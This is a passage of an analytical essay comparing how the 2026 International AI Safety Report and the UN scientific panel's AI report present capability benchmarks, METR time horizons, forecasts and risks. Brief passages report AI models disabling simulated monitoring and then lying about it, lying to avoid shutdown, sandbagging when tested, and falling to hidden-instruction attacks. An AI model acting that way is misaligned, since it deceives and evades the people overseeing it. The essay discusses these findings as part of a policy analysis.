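Shortening also removes counterexamples. In the chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. The summary includes only the success in DARPA's competition, although a minister would have learned more about how uneven AI's abilities were at the time from the contrast between the two contests.

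Shortening can also merge findings that should stay separate. The UN summary describes health workers in poor settings using AI tools "adapted to local languages to deliver better-quality healthcare services". The translated tool was in Rwanda, but the better outcomes were in Kenya, where the support was in English. A health ministry that reads only the summary would think researchers had shown that the translated version works.

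In the UN summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, but doesn't mention that its mandate excludes military AI. A defence official might therefore conclude that the panel left out weapons because it considers them less important. The summary also omits the panel's statement about broad consensus, which is on an earlier page.

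The Panel offers the full UN report only in English and French. Officials who read neither language can read the summary in Arabic or Spanish, but it leaves out the Panel's references, its list of evidence gaps and most of its examples. The UK government also issued separate translations of the interim Safety Report's summary, including one in Spanish. Translating a long report is expensive, but the reference list needs little translation, so the Panel could add it to every version of the summary at almost no cost.

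## Which capabilities and trends get emphasis

Both 2026 reports cite a few test scores early in their accounts of what AI can do, and nearly all of these scores are rising. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begins its evidence chapter with three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers give to one model after another. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

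Bengio and colleagues start their list of key developments with mathematics and programming. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year earlier.

Measures like these suit an assessment because each gives a single number, a computer can usually mark the answers, and researchers can repeat the test whenever a company releases a model. After a year or two there are enough results to plot a trend, and both teams took charts of this kind from Epoch AI. A study of whether AI helps nurses in a district hospital takes far longer, and the next one will probably involve different patients and software, so nobody can plot the two together.

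### Why the scores keep rising

Part of the rise in scores comes from how researchers make and discard tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were filtered against the best models of the time. Scores were therefore bound to start low. Even a new model no better than the old ones would probably have scored higher, because it would have gotten some different questions wrong. Once models get nearly everything right, a test stops being useful and researchers move to a harder one. The benchmarks in a report therefore tend to be ones where scores are still changing.

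Even so, most of the improvement is real. On GPQA Diamond, the share of wrong answers fell from 64% to about 5%, far too large a drop for the choice of questions to explain. The Panel could also have made progress on FrontierMath look more dramatic, since the best models scored under 2% when the test came out in 2024.

Tasks that a computer can mark are easier to train on. Developers now improve models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Test scores in these fields may therefore rise faster than ability at work that is hard to check, such as strategic planning. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence about the new reasoning techniques still comes from mathematics and programming.

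Several weaknesses get much less prominence. In one study cited in the Safety Report, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Robots that follow spoken instructions still struggle with unusual shapes and unexpected events, and a pop-up advertisement can make an agent fail its task. The executive summary mentions, without figures, that models have trouble with physical space and make errors in long tasks, but it leaves out the gap in performance between languages.

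The UN Panel lists languages, physical systems and reliability among the limitations in its summary. It also reports that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing, but in a section on culture, 26 pages after the rising benchmark scores. The lack of progress on this gap may matter more to an education ministry in Addis Ababa than any of the three rising trends.

### Jagged abilities and the evaluation gap

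Bengio and colleagues use two terms to caution readers against taking test scores at face value. They call AI's abilities "jagged" because the same system can excel at a hard task and fail at a simple one, such as counting the objects in a picture. They use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

One cause of the gap is that a model may have seen the questions in training. A short October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), cites a finding that scores can fall by as much as 65% when researchers rephrase the questions. On a programming test whose makers tried to prevent such memorisation, the best model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

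Test tasks are also more neatly defined than real work. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that ran, but people still had to fix its documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19%, though they believed it was speeding them up. Other studies found that programmers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI, so the benefit depends heavily on the task and the person.

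These examples all suggest that tests overstate AI's abilities. But tests can also understate dangerous abilities, because a model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose. The UN Panel includes this point in a list of six measurement problems, and argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, rather than the model alone.

As a warning, "jagged" is too vague to tell a health ministry whether AI does the ministry's own task well. Assessments give numbers for gains but mostly adjectives for limitations, and readers are likely to remember the numbers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI gave numbers for both. It estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks they got in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models. An assessment could similarly print one strong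 and one weak result side by side.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The Safety Report's half-hour figure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that would outlast any single benchmark, so they measured how long tasks take people and how often AI completes them.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying the shell script among four files, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, made over 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for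 which they had no timings.

Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted every attempt as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. Where a task had a graded score, the agent had to reach a threshold that represented human performance. They then fitted a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the "50% time horizon". Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 125 minutes and β is 0.86, the 80% horizon is 25 minutes, so the same model can have a horizon of about two hours or less than half an hour, depending on the success rate required.

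The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. METR (2026) lists reading it as the length of time an AI can work alone among common misunderstandings, and notes that agents usually finish much faster than humans. According to METR's regularly updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on every task.

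The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software problems as staff who already knew the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take one of those staff between 7 and 24 minutes. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but their performance improved at a similar rate to that on less messy tasks.

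The estimates are also less precise than a smooth chart makes them look. With the larger set of 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting method, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

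Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls METR's research flawed and its tasks unrealistic. This objection affects the estimated time horizons more than their upward trend, since models improved similarly on messy tasks. A reanalysis of METR's data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, finds that the 80% time horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If so, the Safety Report's half-hour figure should be about three minutes.

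### One study in two reports

| Where the finding appears | Success rate | Length of task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 update to the Safety Report | 50% | From 18 minutes to over two hours in a year | Not stated |
| 2026 Safety Report, key developments | "Reliably" | From under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year | Not stated |
| 2026 Safety Report, chapter 1 | 50% and 80% | Just over two hours, and 25 minutes | Seven months |
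| UN report, summary | Not stated | Not stated | Four to seven months |
| UN report, chart | Not stated | Plotted on the chart | 6.6 months, then 4.6 |

The figure fell from over two hours in the October update to half an hour in February's list of key developments because the team switched from a 50% success rate to an 80% one. Someone who read both might think AI had got worse. The stricter rate makes sense for officials, who rarely want a system that fails half the time, but "reliably" is too strong a word for a system that fails one time in five. The team acknowledges in the chapter that 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

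Another figure in the Safety Report doesn't fit METR's curve. The report says that models with 50% success on tasks of two and a half hours fall below 25% on four-hour tasks. With an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes, the curve gives about 40% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on the few long tasks, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

The UN Panel's summary gives a growth rate without a starting point, so a doubling could mean that tasks grew from one second to two. Its range probably comes from METR's January revision, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 but every 131 days from 2023. The difference suggests that progress sped up, but the summary gives only the range, which readers could mistake for uncertainty about a steady rate.

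### From trends to statements about 2030

Both groups use the trend to make forecasts. Bengio and colleagues write that if the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it could reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The UN Panel similarly forecasts tasks lasting days or weeks, but gives no date beyond "soon".

The two ends of the UN Panel's range of doubling times give results that are far apart within a few years. Starting from half-hour tasks, four years of doubling every seven months gives tasks of 58 hours, or about seven working days. Doubling every four months gives tasks of 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work. In the reanalysis of METR's data, four differently shaped curves fit the past equally well but led to different forecasts.

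Bengio's team also used the OECD's four scenarios, each with a historical parallel. If progress stalls, as passenger aircraft speeds did after 1960, AI in 2030 will still be unreliable and need a lot of human support. If it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did, AI will resemble a useful assistant. If it continues at the recent pace, as progress in computer chips did under Moore's law, AI will handle many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did, AI will match or surpass people at cognitive work.

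The scenarios let a government check whether a plan would work in all four futures. The parallels are less useful, because someone can find a precedent for almost any outcome. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but gives no probabilities, so a reader who sees four boxes of similar length may assume each has a 25% chance. In a separate pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to produce six years of advances in two. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records in general forecasting.

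The team also used forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Yet by July 2026 the UN Panel reported a score of 88%, on a set that also includes graduate-level and research-level problems. This miss is a reason to treat the 8% with caution, though it doesn't discredit the other forecasts, such as that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

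Including this material went beyond what a scientific assessment usually does. Bengio describes it in the foreword as new research, and the team says it developed the forecasts with the institute and the scenarios with the OECD. The team therefore helped produce some of the evidence it reported, and other researchers had little time to criticise it first. The material was still worth including, because the team found few projections outside software, and governments have to plan for 2030 anyway. If a label had separated these pages from the review of published studies, readers would have known how much outside scrutiny the pages had received.

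### Statements that later results overtook

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the Safety Report's cut-off date, METR published an estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes at 50% success, more than double the "just over two hours" in the Safety Report. The Safety Report's figure was therefore out of date more than six weeks before publication. The trend was also becoming outdated. Doubling every seven months would multiply the horizon by 2.4 in nine months, but in January one of the study's main authors estimated that it had grown about sixfold in that time.

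Specialists also found it hard to keep up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviews forecasts from 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. By early March, the software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

By autumn 2026, AI systems were reaching or nearing the maximum scores on the measures at the front of both reports. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores at that summer's mathematical olympiad. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September.

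The Safety Report also lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

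The list also included carrying out projects lasting several days without help, for which the evidence is mixed. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page and warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. But OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was up from 23% in March but far below what METR's tidier tasks would suggest.

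| What most experts agreed AI could not do | Later evidence | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve problems that need novel insight | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | Yes, in mathematics |
| Carry out projects of several days independently | METR's 16-hour limit, and OpenAI's 46% on much shorter tasks | Partly at most |
| Avoid false statements with very high reliability | The UN Panel still listed factual errors as a limitation in July 2026 | Not by then |
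| Do useful physical work, such as housework | The UN Panel still listed physical systems as a limitation | Not by then |
| Perform as well in languages with little online text as in English | The UN Panel found that the gap was not narrowing | Not by then |

The clearest change came in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. Officials could have made a fair guess about which statements would last from how easily a computer could mark the task.

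The writers can't avoid a cut-off date, but they could make it easier to notice when findings are out of date. The list of key developments describes what agents can do "now", which in a report from February 2026 meant the previous autumn. Adding the model and month of each test would take a few more words, and someone reading the report a year later would know to look for newer results.

### Key Updates and thematic briefs

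Bengio's team introduced Key Updates because, in the words of the foreword to the first, the field moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication". The first, in October 2025, covered improved capabilities and what they meant for several risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards. For instance, Bengio reported that attackers who get ten tries at misleading a model with hidden or disguised instructions still succeed about half the time.

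For the first update, the team chose areas with "especially significant changes" since January 2025 and risks on which there was substantial new evidence. The UN Panel plans its thematic briefs for pressing issues "as they arise", and its brief of September 2026 followed the Hugging Face breach. Neither group has set a threshold for what counts as significant or pressing. This lets both respond flexibly, but it gives sudden events an advantage over slow trends. A break-in, which has a date and a victim, is more likely to prompt a special publication than a steady increase in the length of tasks AI can do, and a language gap that stays the same is even less likely to prompt one.

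It would help if the team issued a one-page update whenever a headline figure doubled or AI did something on the list of things it could not do. METR's estimate of 19 December would have met the first condition before the 2026 edition came out. At the UN Panel's doubling time of four to seven months, task length alone would prompt two or three updates a year. The updates could follow the example of METR's web page, which has a dated log of every new model and of the March correction.

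However, the rule would need a measure that still works. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of them. Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. A comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* estimates that the existing human timings took several researcher-years to produce, and adds that most tasks of more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. Future updates may therefore have to rely more on records of real work, such as OpenAI's, which outsiders can't easily reproduce.

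## Which risks get emphasis

Fraud, unemployment and loss of human control have no common unit, so how much room each one deserves in an assessment is a matter of judgement. The page numbers in the Safety Report's contents lists show roughly how long each section is, which gives an approximate record of those judgements. The UN Panel organised its report by theme rather than by risk, so the last column of this table describes where each topic appears.

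| Risk | Pages, interim edition 2024 | Pages, January 2025 | Pages, February 2026 | UN report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 1 | 5 | 5 | Deepfakes appear in several sections |
| Manipulation of opinion | 2 | 5 | 7 | Own section |
| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 | Two-page box and parts of two sections |
| Biological and chemical risks | 2 | 9 | 7 | A few sentences, mostly on gaps in the evidence |
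| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 5 | Several passages on factual errors |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 | Part of a section on AI agents |
| Labour market | 3 | 9 | 5 | Part of a two-page section on the economy |
| Human autonomy | None | None | 7 | Part of a section on human flourishing |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | None | A few list items |
| Global AI divide | 1 | 4 | None | Own section |
| Market concentration | 1 | 5 | None | Own section |
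| Environment | 1 | 11 | None | One list item and an evidence gap |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | None | A few list items |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | None | Brief mentions |
| Child safety | No own section | No own section | No own section | Parts of two sections |
| Exclusion of languages | With bias | No own section | No own section | Parts of several sections, a box and a map |
| Total | 22 | 87 | 51 | |

In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team gave 38 of these 87 pages to the six topics that it dropped a year later. The section on loss of control shrank from ten pages to eight, but it became the longest on any risk because the team had cut the eleven pages on the environment. Its share of the pages on the seven risks that have sections in both full editions fell slightly, from 10 of 49 (20%) to 8 of 44 (18%). The only new section, on human autonomy, is mostly about products that people already use, such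 as chatbots and AI companions.

The discussion of openly released models moved from the chapter on risks, where it took up eight pages at the end in 2025 (not included in the table), to the chapter on managing risks, where it took up six pages in 2026. Gaps between languages, which the interim edition had covered alongside bias, moved to the chapter on capabilities.

Page counts are a poor measure of small differences in emphasis. In 2024 Bengio gave loss of control about three pages and bias about two, but each count could be wrong by almost a page in either direction, because sections can start or end anywhere on a page. Charts also inflate the counts. The five pages on jobs in the 2026 edition include a world map and a graph of how fast Americans adopted AI, so the text itself takes up less than five pages. A long section can also be mostly reassuring about a risk, which a page count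 doesn't show.

### Loss of control

Loss of control gets more pages than any other risk in the 2026 summary by Bengio and colleagues, even though they write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They explain that it would require a system capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use its abilities that way, and a setting that gives it the chance. The evidence on abilities comes mostly from laboratories. Some models have switched off simulated monitoring and then given false accounts of what they did, but in one such experiment the researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". Models that behaved this way usually made basic mistakes or got caught, and none could have combined the necessary skills for long in the real world.

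Loss of control is in the report because of the mandate, since governments at Bletchley had named problems of control among the risks of frontier AI. Severity explains the length of the discussion better than the mandate or the strength of the evidence does. Some experts think the outcome could be human extinction, although others consider the whole scenario implausible. Economists have far more real-world data on jobs, yet jobs got three fewer pages. Unfamiliarity also adds length, because officials know what unemployment is, but to make loss of control understandable the team included a table of seven capabilities and a box on how AI systems acquire goals that nobody intended.

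The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts loss of control after child abuse images, mental health, persuasion and cyberattacks in its UN summary, but describes it in more alarming terms than Bengio's team did. The Panel relies largely on laboratory behaviour and warns that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. It leaves out the Bengio team's finding that systems still lacked the abilities for a severe loss of control, and doesn't explain why it might have disagreed. A minister who read the two summaries five months apart could conclude that the danger had arrived in between. AI had certainly improved, but the study cited in the Panel's full report for models lying to avoid shutdown dates from 2024. At least part of the difference therefore comes from what each group kept when it summarised its evidence.

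The breach of Hugging Face that summer gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI evidence from outside the laboratory. When the Panel released its brief on the incident, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The Panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

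Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated it as a problem of AI agents. They argue that the Panel presents corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and neglects liability, a tool that governments already know how to use. The label matters because it suggests who should act. If misalignment was the main cause, a government might pay for research on training methods, but if the company was careless, a court or regulator could hold it responsible.

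These explanations are compatible, since a company can be liable for an accident even if nobody fully understands its technical cause. The Panel also reviewed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in other industries, and its July report had called for liability rules that take account of AI agents. But the brief's title mentions misalignment and the risk of losing human control, not security failures. If carelessness is the default interpretation, Tucker and colleagues have a fair complaint about the emphasis.

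### Jobs

The UN Panel contrasts a roughly 15% fall in relative employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Denmark. It doesn't describe how economists obtained either result, though the meaning of the contrast depends heavily on their methods.

The American figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then followed employment in each group by age after the release of ChatGPT. For the Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours,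 and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

A relative decline of 15% compares the change in young people's employment in exposed occupations with the change in other occupations. It isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For example, if employment of young people fell by 10% in exposed occupations and rose by 6% in the others, the ratio would be 0.90/1.06, or about 0.85, which is a relative decline of 15%. Much of the decline could come from employers hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing anyone.

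Both results could be true of the same country. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their employment falls by 15%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 0.08 × 15% = 1.2%, which is easy to miss. The studies also make different comparisons. If every employer in an occupation hired fewer beginners, the American method would detect the change, but comparing chatbot users with non-users in that occupation might not.

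The Panel's two examples are weak evidence for its view that institutions explain the difference between countries. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They also cite American research that found falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs, and a British study that found that firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. The clearest division in this evidence is between beginners and everyone else, but the Panel's examples suggest a division between countries. A labour ministry that followed the Panel might study Danish institutions when it would do better to examine its own entry-level jobs.

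The Safety Report's summary describes the evidence more accurately. It says there is no effect on overall employment so far, but "some signs of declining demand for early-career workers" in some exposed occupations, "such as writing". The example is slightly misleading because the chapter's evidence on writing comes from an online marketplace for freelancers, and the chapter doesn't say that these writers were young. Writing jobs there fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release.

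Neither the American nor the Danish result appears in the UN summary. Its only figure on employment is that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The body of the report gives roughly 60% since 1940, and only for the United States. The Panel does warn in the summary that AI could displace workers if governments don't invest in skills and institutions. But the summary gives no figure for the recent decline to set beside the reassuring history, although the report contains both.

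### Child safety and neglected languages

Children are much more prominent in the UN report than in the Safety Report. The UN summary's first example of a risk is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, together with sexual deepfakes. The report later cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Safety Report covers abuse images and their spread in schools in its section on fake content, says their overall prevalence is unclear, and doesn't mention children in its summary.

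Membership is a more likely explanation for this difference than the mandates, which both allowed the subject. Bengio's team had already kept sexual deepfakes within its scope, so it could have added a sentence about children to the summary without changing its rules. The UN Panel includes Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics known for research on children's lives online. Staff of the UN human rights office were among the rapporteurs who supported the Panel, and their involvement may have encouraged it to treat child safety as a matter of children's rights. Nobody has published a record of who proposed which passage, so this remains an inference.

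The extra attention is easy to justify because the harm is severe and its victims can do little to protect themselves. But the Panel's wording sometimes goes beyond its evidence. It says that AI-generated abuse material is increasing "exponentially". Showing this would require figures for several years, but the Panel cites only the more than 8,000 images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed in 2025.

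The two groups also differ on chatbots and mental health. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no clear evidence" that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. They report that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 490,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as psychosis or mania. Many people therefore need help, but a service with 700 million users would have many such people even if it harmed no one. The UN summary links flattering chatbots to severe incidents, "including documented deaths". The deaths are real, but the Panel acknowledges in a later section that the chatbots' role in them is an allegation in court cases. Someone who read only the summary would probably think researchers had established the cause.

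For languages, the mandate explains more. When the Safety Report's team dropped bias, it lost the obvious place to discuss them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could discuss them as a matter of culture, health, safety or unequal access, and did all four. Its members' expertise also helped. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations they need for inclusion in AI systems. This estimate comes from a 2026 preprint co-written by Panel member Anna Korhonen, which the Panel cites in five places. Another member, Tuka Alhanai, is the first author of a study the Panel cites on improving AI for African languages.

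Members of an assessment often cite their own work, and excluding it would leave out some of the best research on little-studied subjects. The Panel also cites papers by Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, another member. But a reader who sees the 1,000-language estimate in two sections might take it for two findings. The Panel could mark references that a member co-wrote, as the Safety Report does for those from AI companies, and ask someone else to check how it used them.

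### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

Groups including AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decision-making, have argued that talk of future catastrophes distracts governments from people AI already harms. There is a good case for this view. Ministers have limited time and staff. Present harms have identifiable victims, and existing laws, such as bans on discrimination, would often help them. Future risks are harder to act on, and the companies that build the most advanced models hold much of the expertise about them. A government that concentrates on those risks may therefore come to depend on these companies for advice while neglecting complaints about products already on sale.

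The page counts only partly support this argument, because Bengio's team didn't use the space it freed to cover future risks. Much of the remaining text is about present harms, including scams, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and dependence on chatbots. The UN summary also puts current harms before possible future ones. Critics have a stronger case about the people the 2026 edition leaves out, such as job applicants whom biased software has ranked too low.

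*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the claim that one worry drives out another. But people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, while a ministry with one vacancy has to choose between an expert on discrimination and an expert on AI agents.

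Some policies address more than one risk, so an assessor can describe them once and mention each risk without choosing which to emphasize. A rule that companies must report serious incidents would cover both a chatbot that harms a child and an AI agent that escapes from a test. Independent access to models would help researchers who study bias as well as those who study deception. Other measures compete for money. For example, removing abusive images of children from the internet and researching the goals of AI agents need separate spending, because progress on one does little for the other.

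### Whether the tone is too dark or too mild

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, complained about the negative tone of the interim Safety Report, and someone could make a similar complaint about the UN report. The Panel promises a balanced analysis "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", and the report's summary begins by calling AI's potential benefits enormous. But none of the eight headings in the chapter on the evidence names a benefit, although one is about the conditions that make AI useful. The co-chairs were gloomier at the launch. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa said that on the present path humanity would fail to realise AI's promised gains.

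Excessive pessimism about AI does harm. The Panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy and, with good follow-up care, saved thousands from preventable blindness. If a health ministry delayed a similar programme because AI in general sounded dangerous, some patients would lose their sight. A minister who has heard only speeches about AI may not realise that the danger and the benefit come from different kinds of system.

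Bengio's statement is also less informative than it sounds. Science can't guarantee that a new aeroplane will never crash, so the lack of a guarantee is consistent with a risk of one in a million or one in three. Bengio could reply that engineers can estimate how often an aeroplane will fail, and that nobody can yet do this for a highly autonomous AI system. Telling a government that this estimate is missing would be more useful than telling it that there is no guarantee.

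Both groups include good news where they have it, which counts against the charge of gloom. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are, on the whole, becoming "more reliable, secure, and trustworthy", and that present systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control. Including the latter point suggests that they were not trying to frighten ministers.

Other readers could object that the same team understates the worst risks. The chapter on loss of control opens by saying that some experts believe it could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The executive summary mentions neither outcome, so an official who reads only the summary could picture loss of control as a long and expensive computer failure. The possibility of extinction is the main reason many experts think the topic deserves attention despite thin evidence, so without it the official has little reason to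 put this risk ahead of better documented ones. The UN summary refers to "catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't mention extinction either.

The section also covers only what the team calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In the passive version, people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, even though no system resists. The team mentions the passive version in a footnote and discusses similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. Someone who considers the passive version more likely could reasonably say that the longest section on risk leaves out half the subject.

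Bengio's team has a good reason to be cautious, because experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible at all, and including the risk in a three-page summary might make sceptical governments distrust the rest. But the team could have reported the disagreement in one sentence: "Some experts think loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others consider this implausible." That sentence is accurate, and both sides could sign it without giving up their views. It would also partly answer the complaint about gloom by showing readers that many experts aren't convinced.

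### Evidence that emphasis changes policy

People on both sides of these disputes assume that the reports influence governments. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations before the UN report came out, argued that the Panel could give governments a shared basis for policy. Salvaggio expects the Panel's definition of AI to change policy for the worse. Both claims are predictions, and there is little direct evidence so far that giving a risk more or less space in either report changed what a government did.

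The Panel has access to decision-makers. It released its brief on loss of control as world leaders gathered in New York, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. This access makes it possible for the Panel to influence officials, but those who invite an expert on loss of control may already have been worried about it.

In European rules, the Safety Report's influence is hard to separate from concerns that experts already shared. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These closely match sections of the Safety Report, and Bengio helped to lead the drafting of the code. Yet the EU's AI Act, which the European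 Parliament approved two months before the interim Safety Report appeared, already mentioned most of these dangers. The report may have strengthened the case for the list, but it can't have been the original source. The same experts and worries probably influenced all three documents.

The Safety Report notes that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into law. These steps followed the report's first full edition, but several companies had already promised such plans at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the timing is little evidence that the report prompted them.

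Better evidence on whether emphasis affects policy would be fairly easy to collect. Governments could record which findings they used when drafting a law or setting a research budget, and what they had planned to do before reading the report. Researchers could also give officials summaries that start with different risks, such as loss of control or child safety, and ask them to divide an imaginary budget. If the order made no difference, the dispute over emphasis would matter less than either side supposes, but if it changed how officials divided the budget, the authors would have a strong reason to explain how they chose it.
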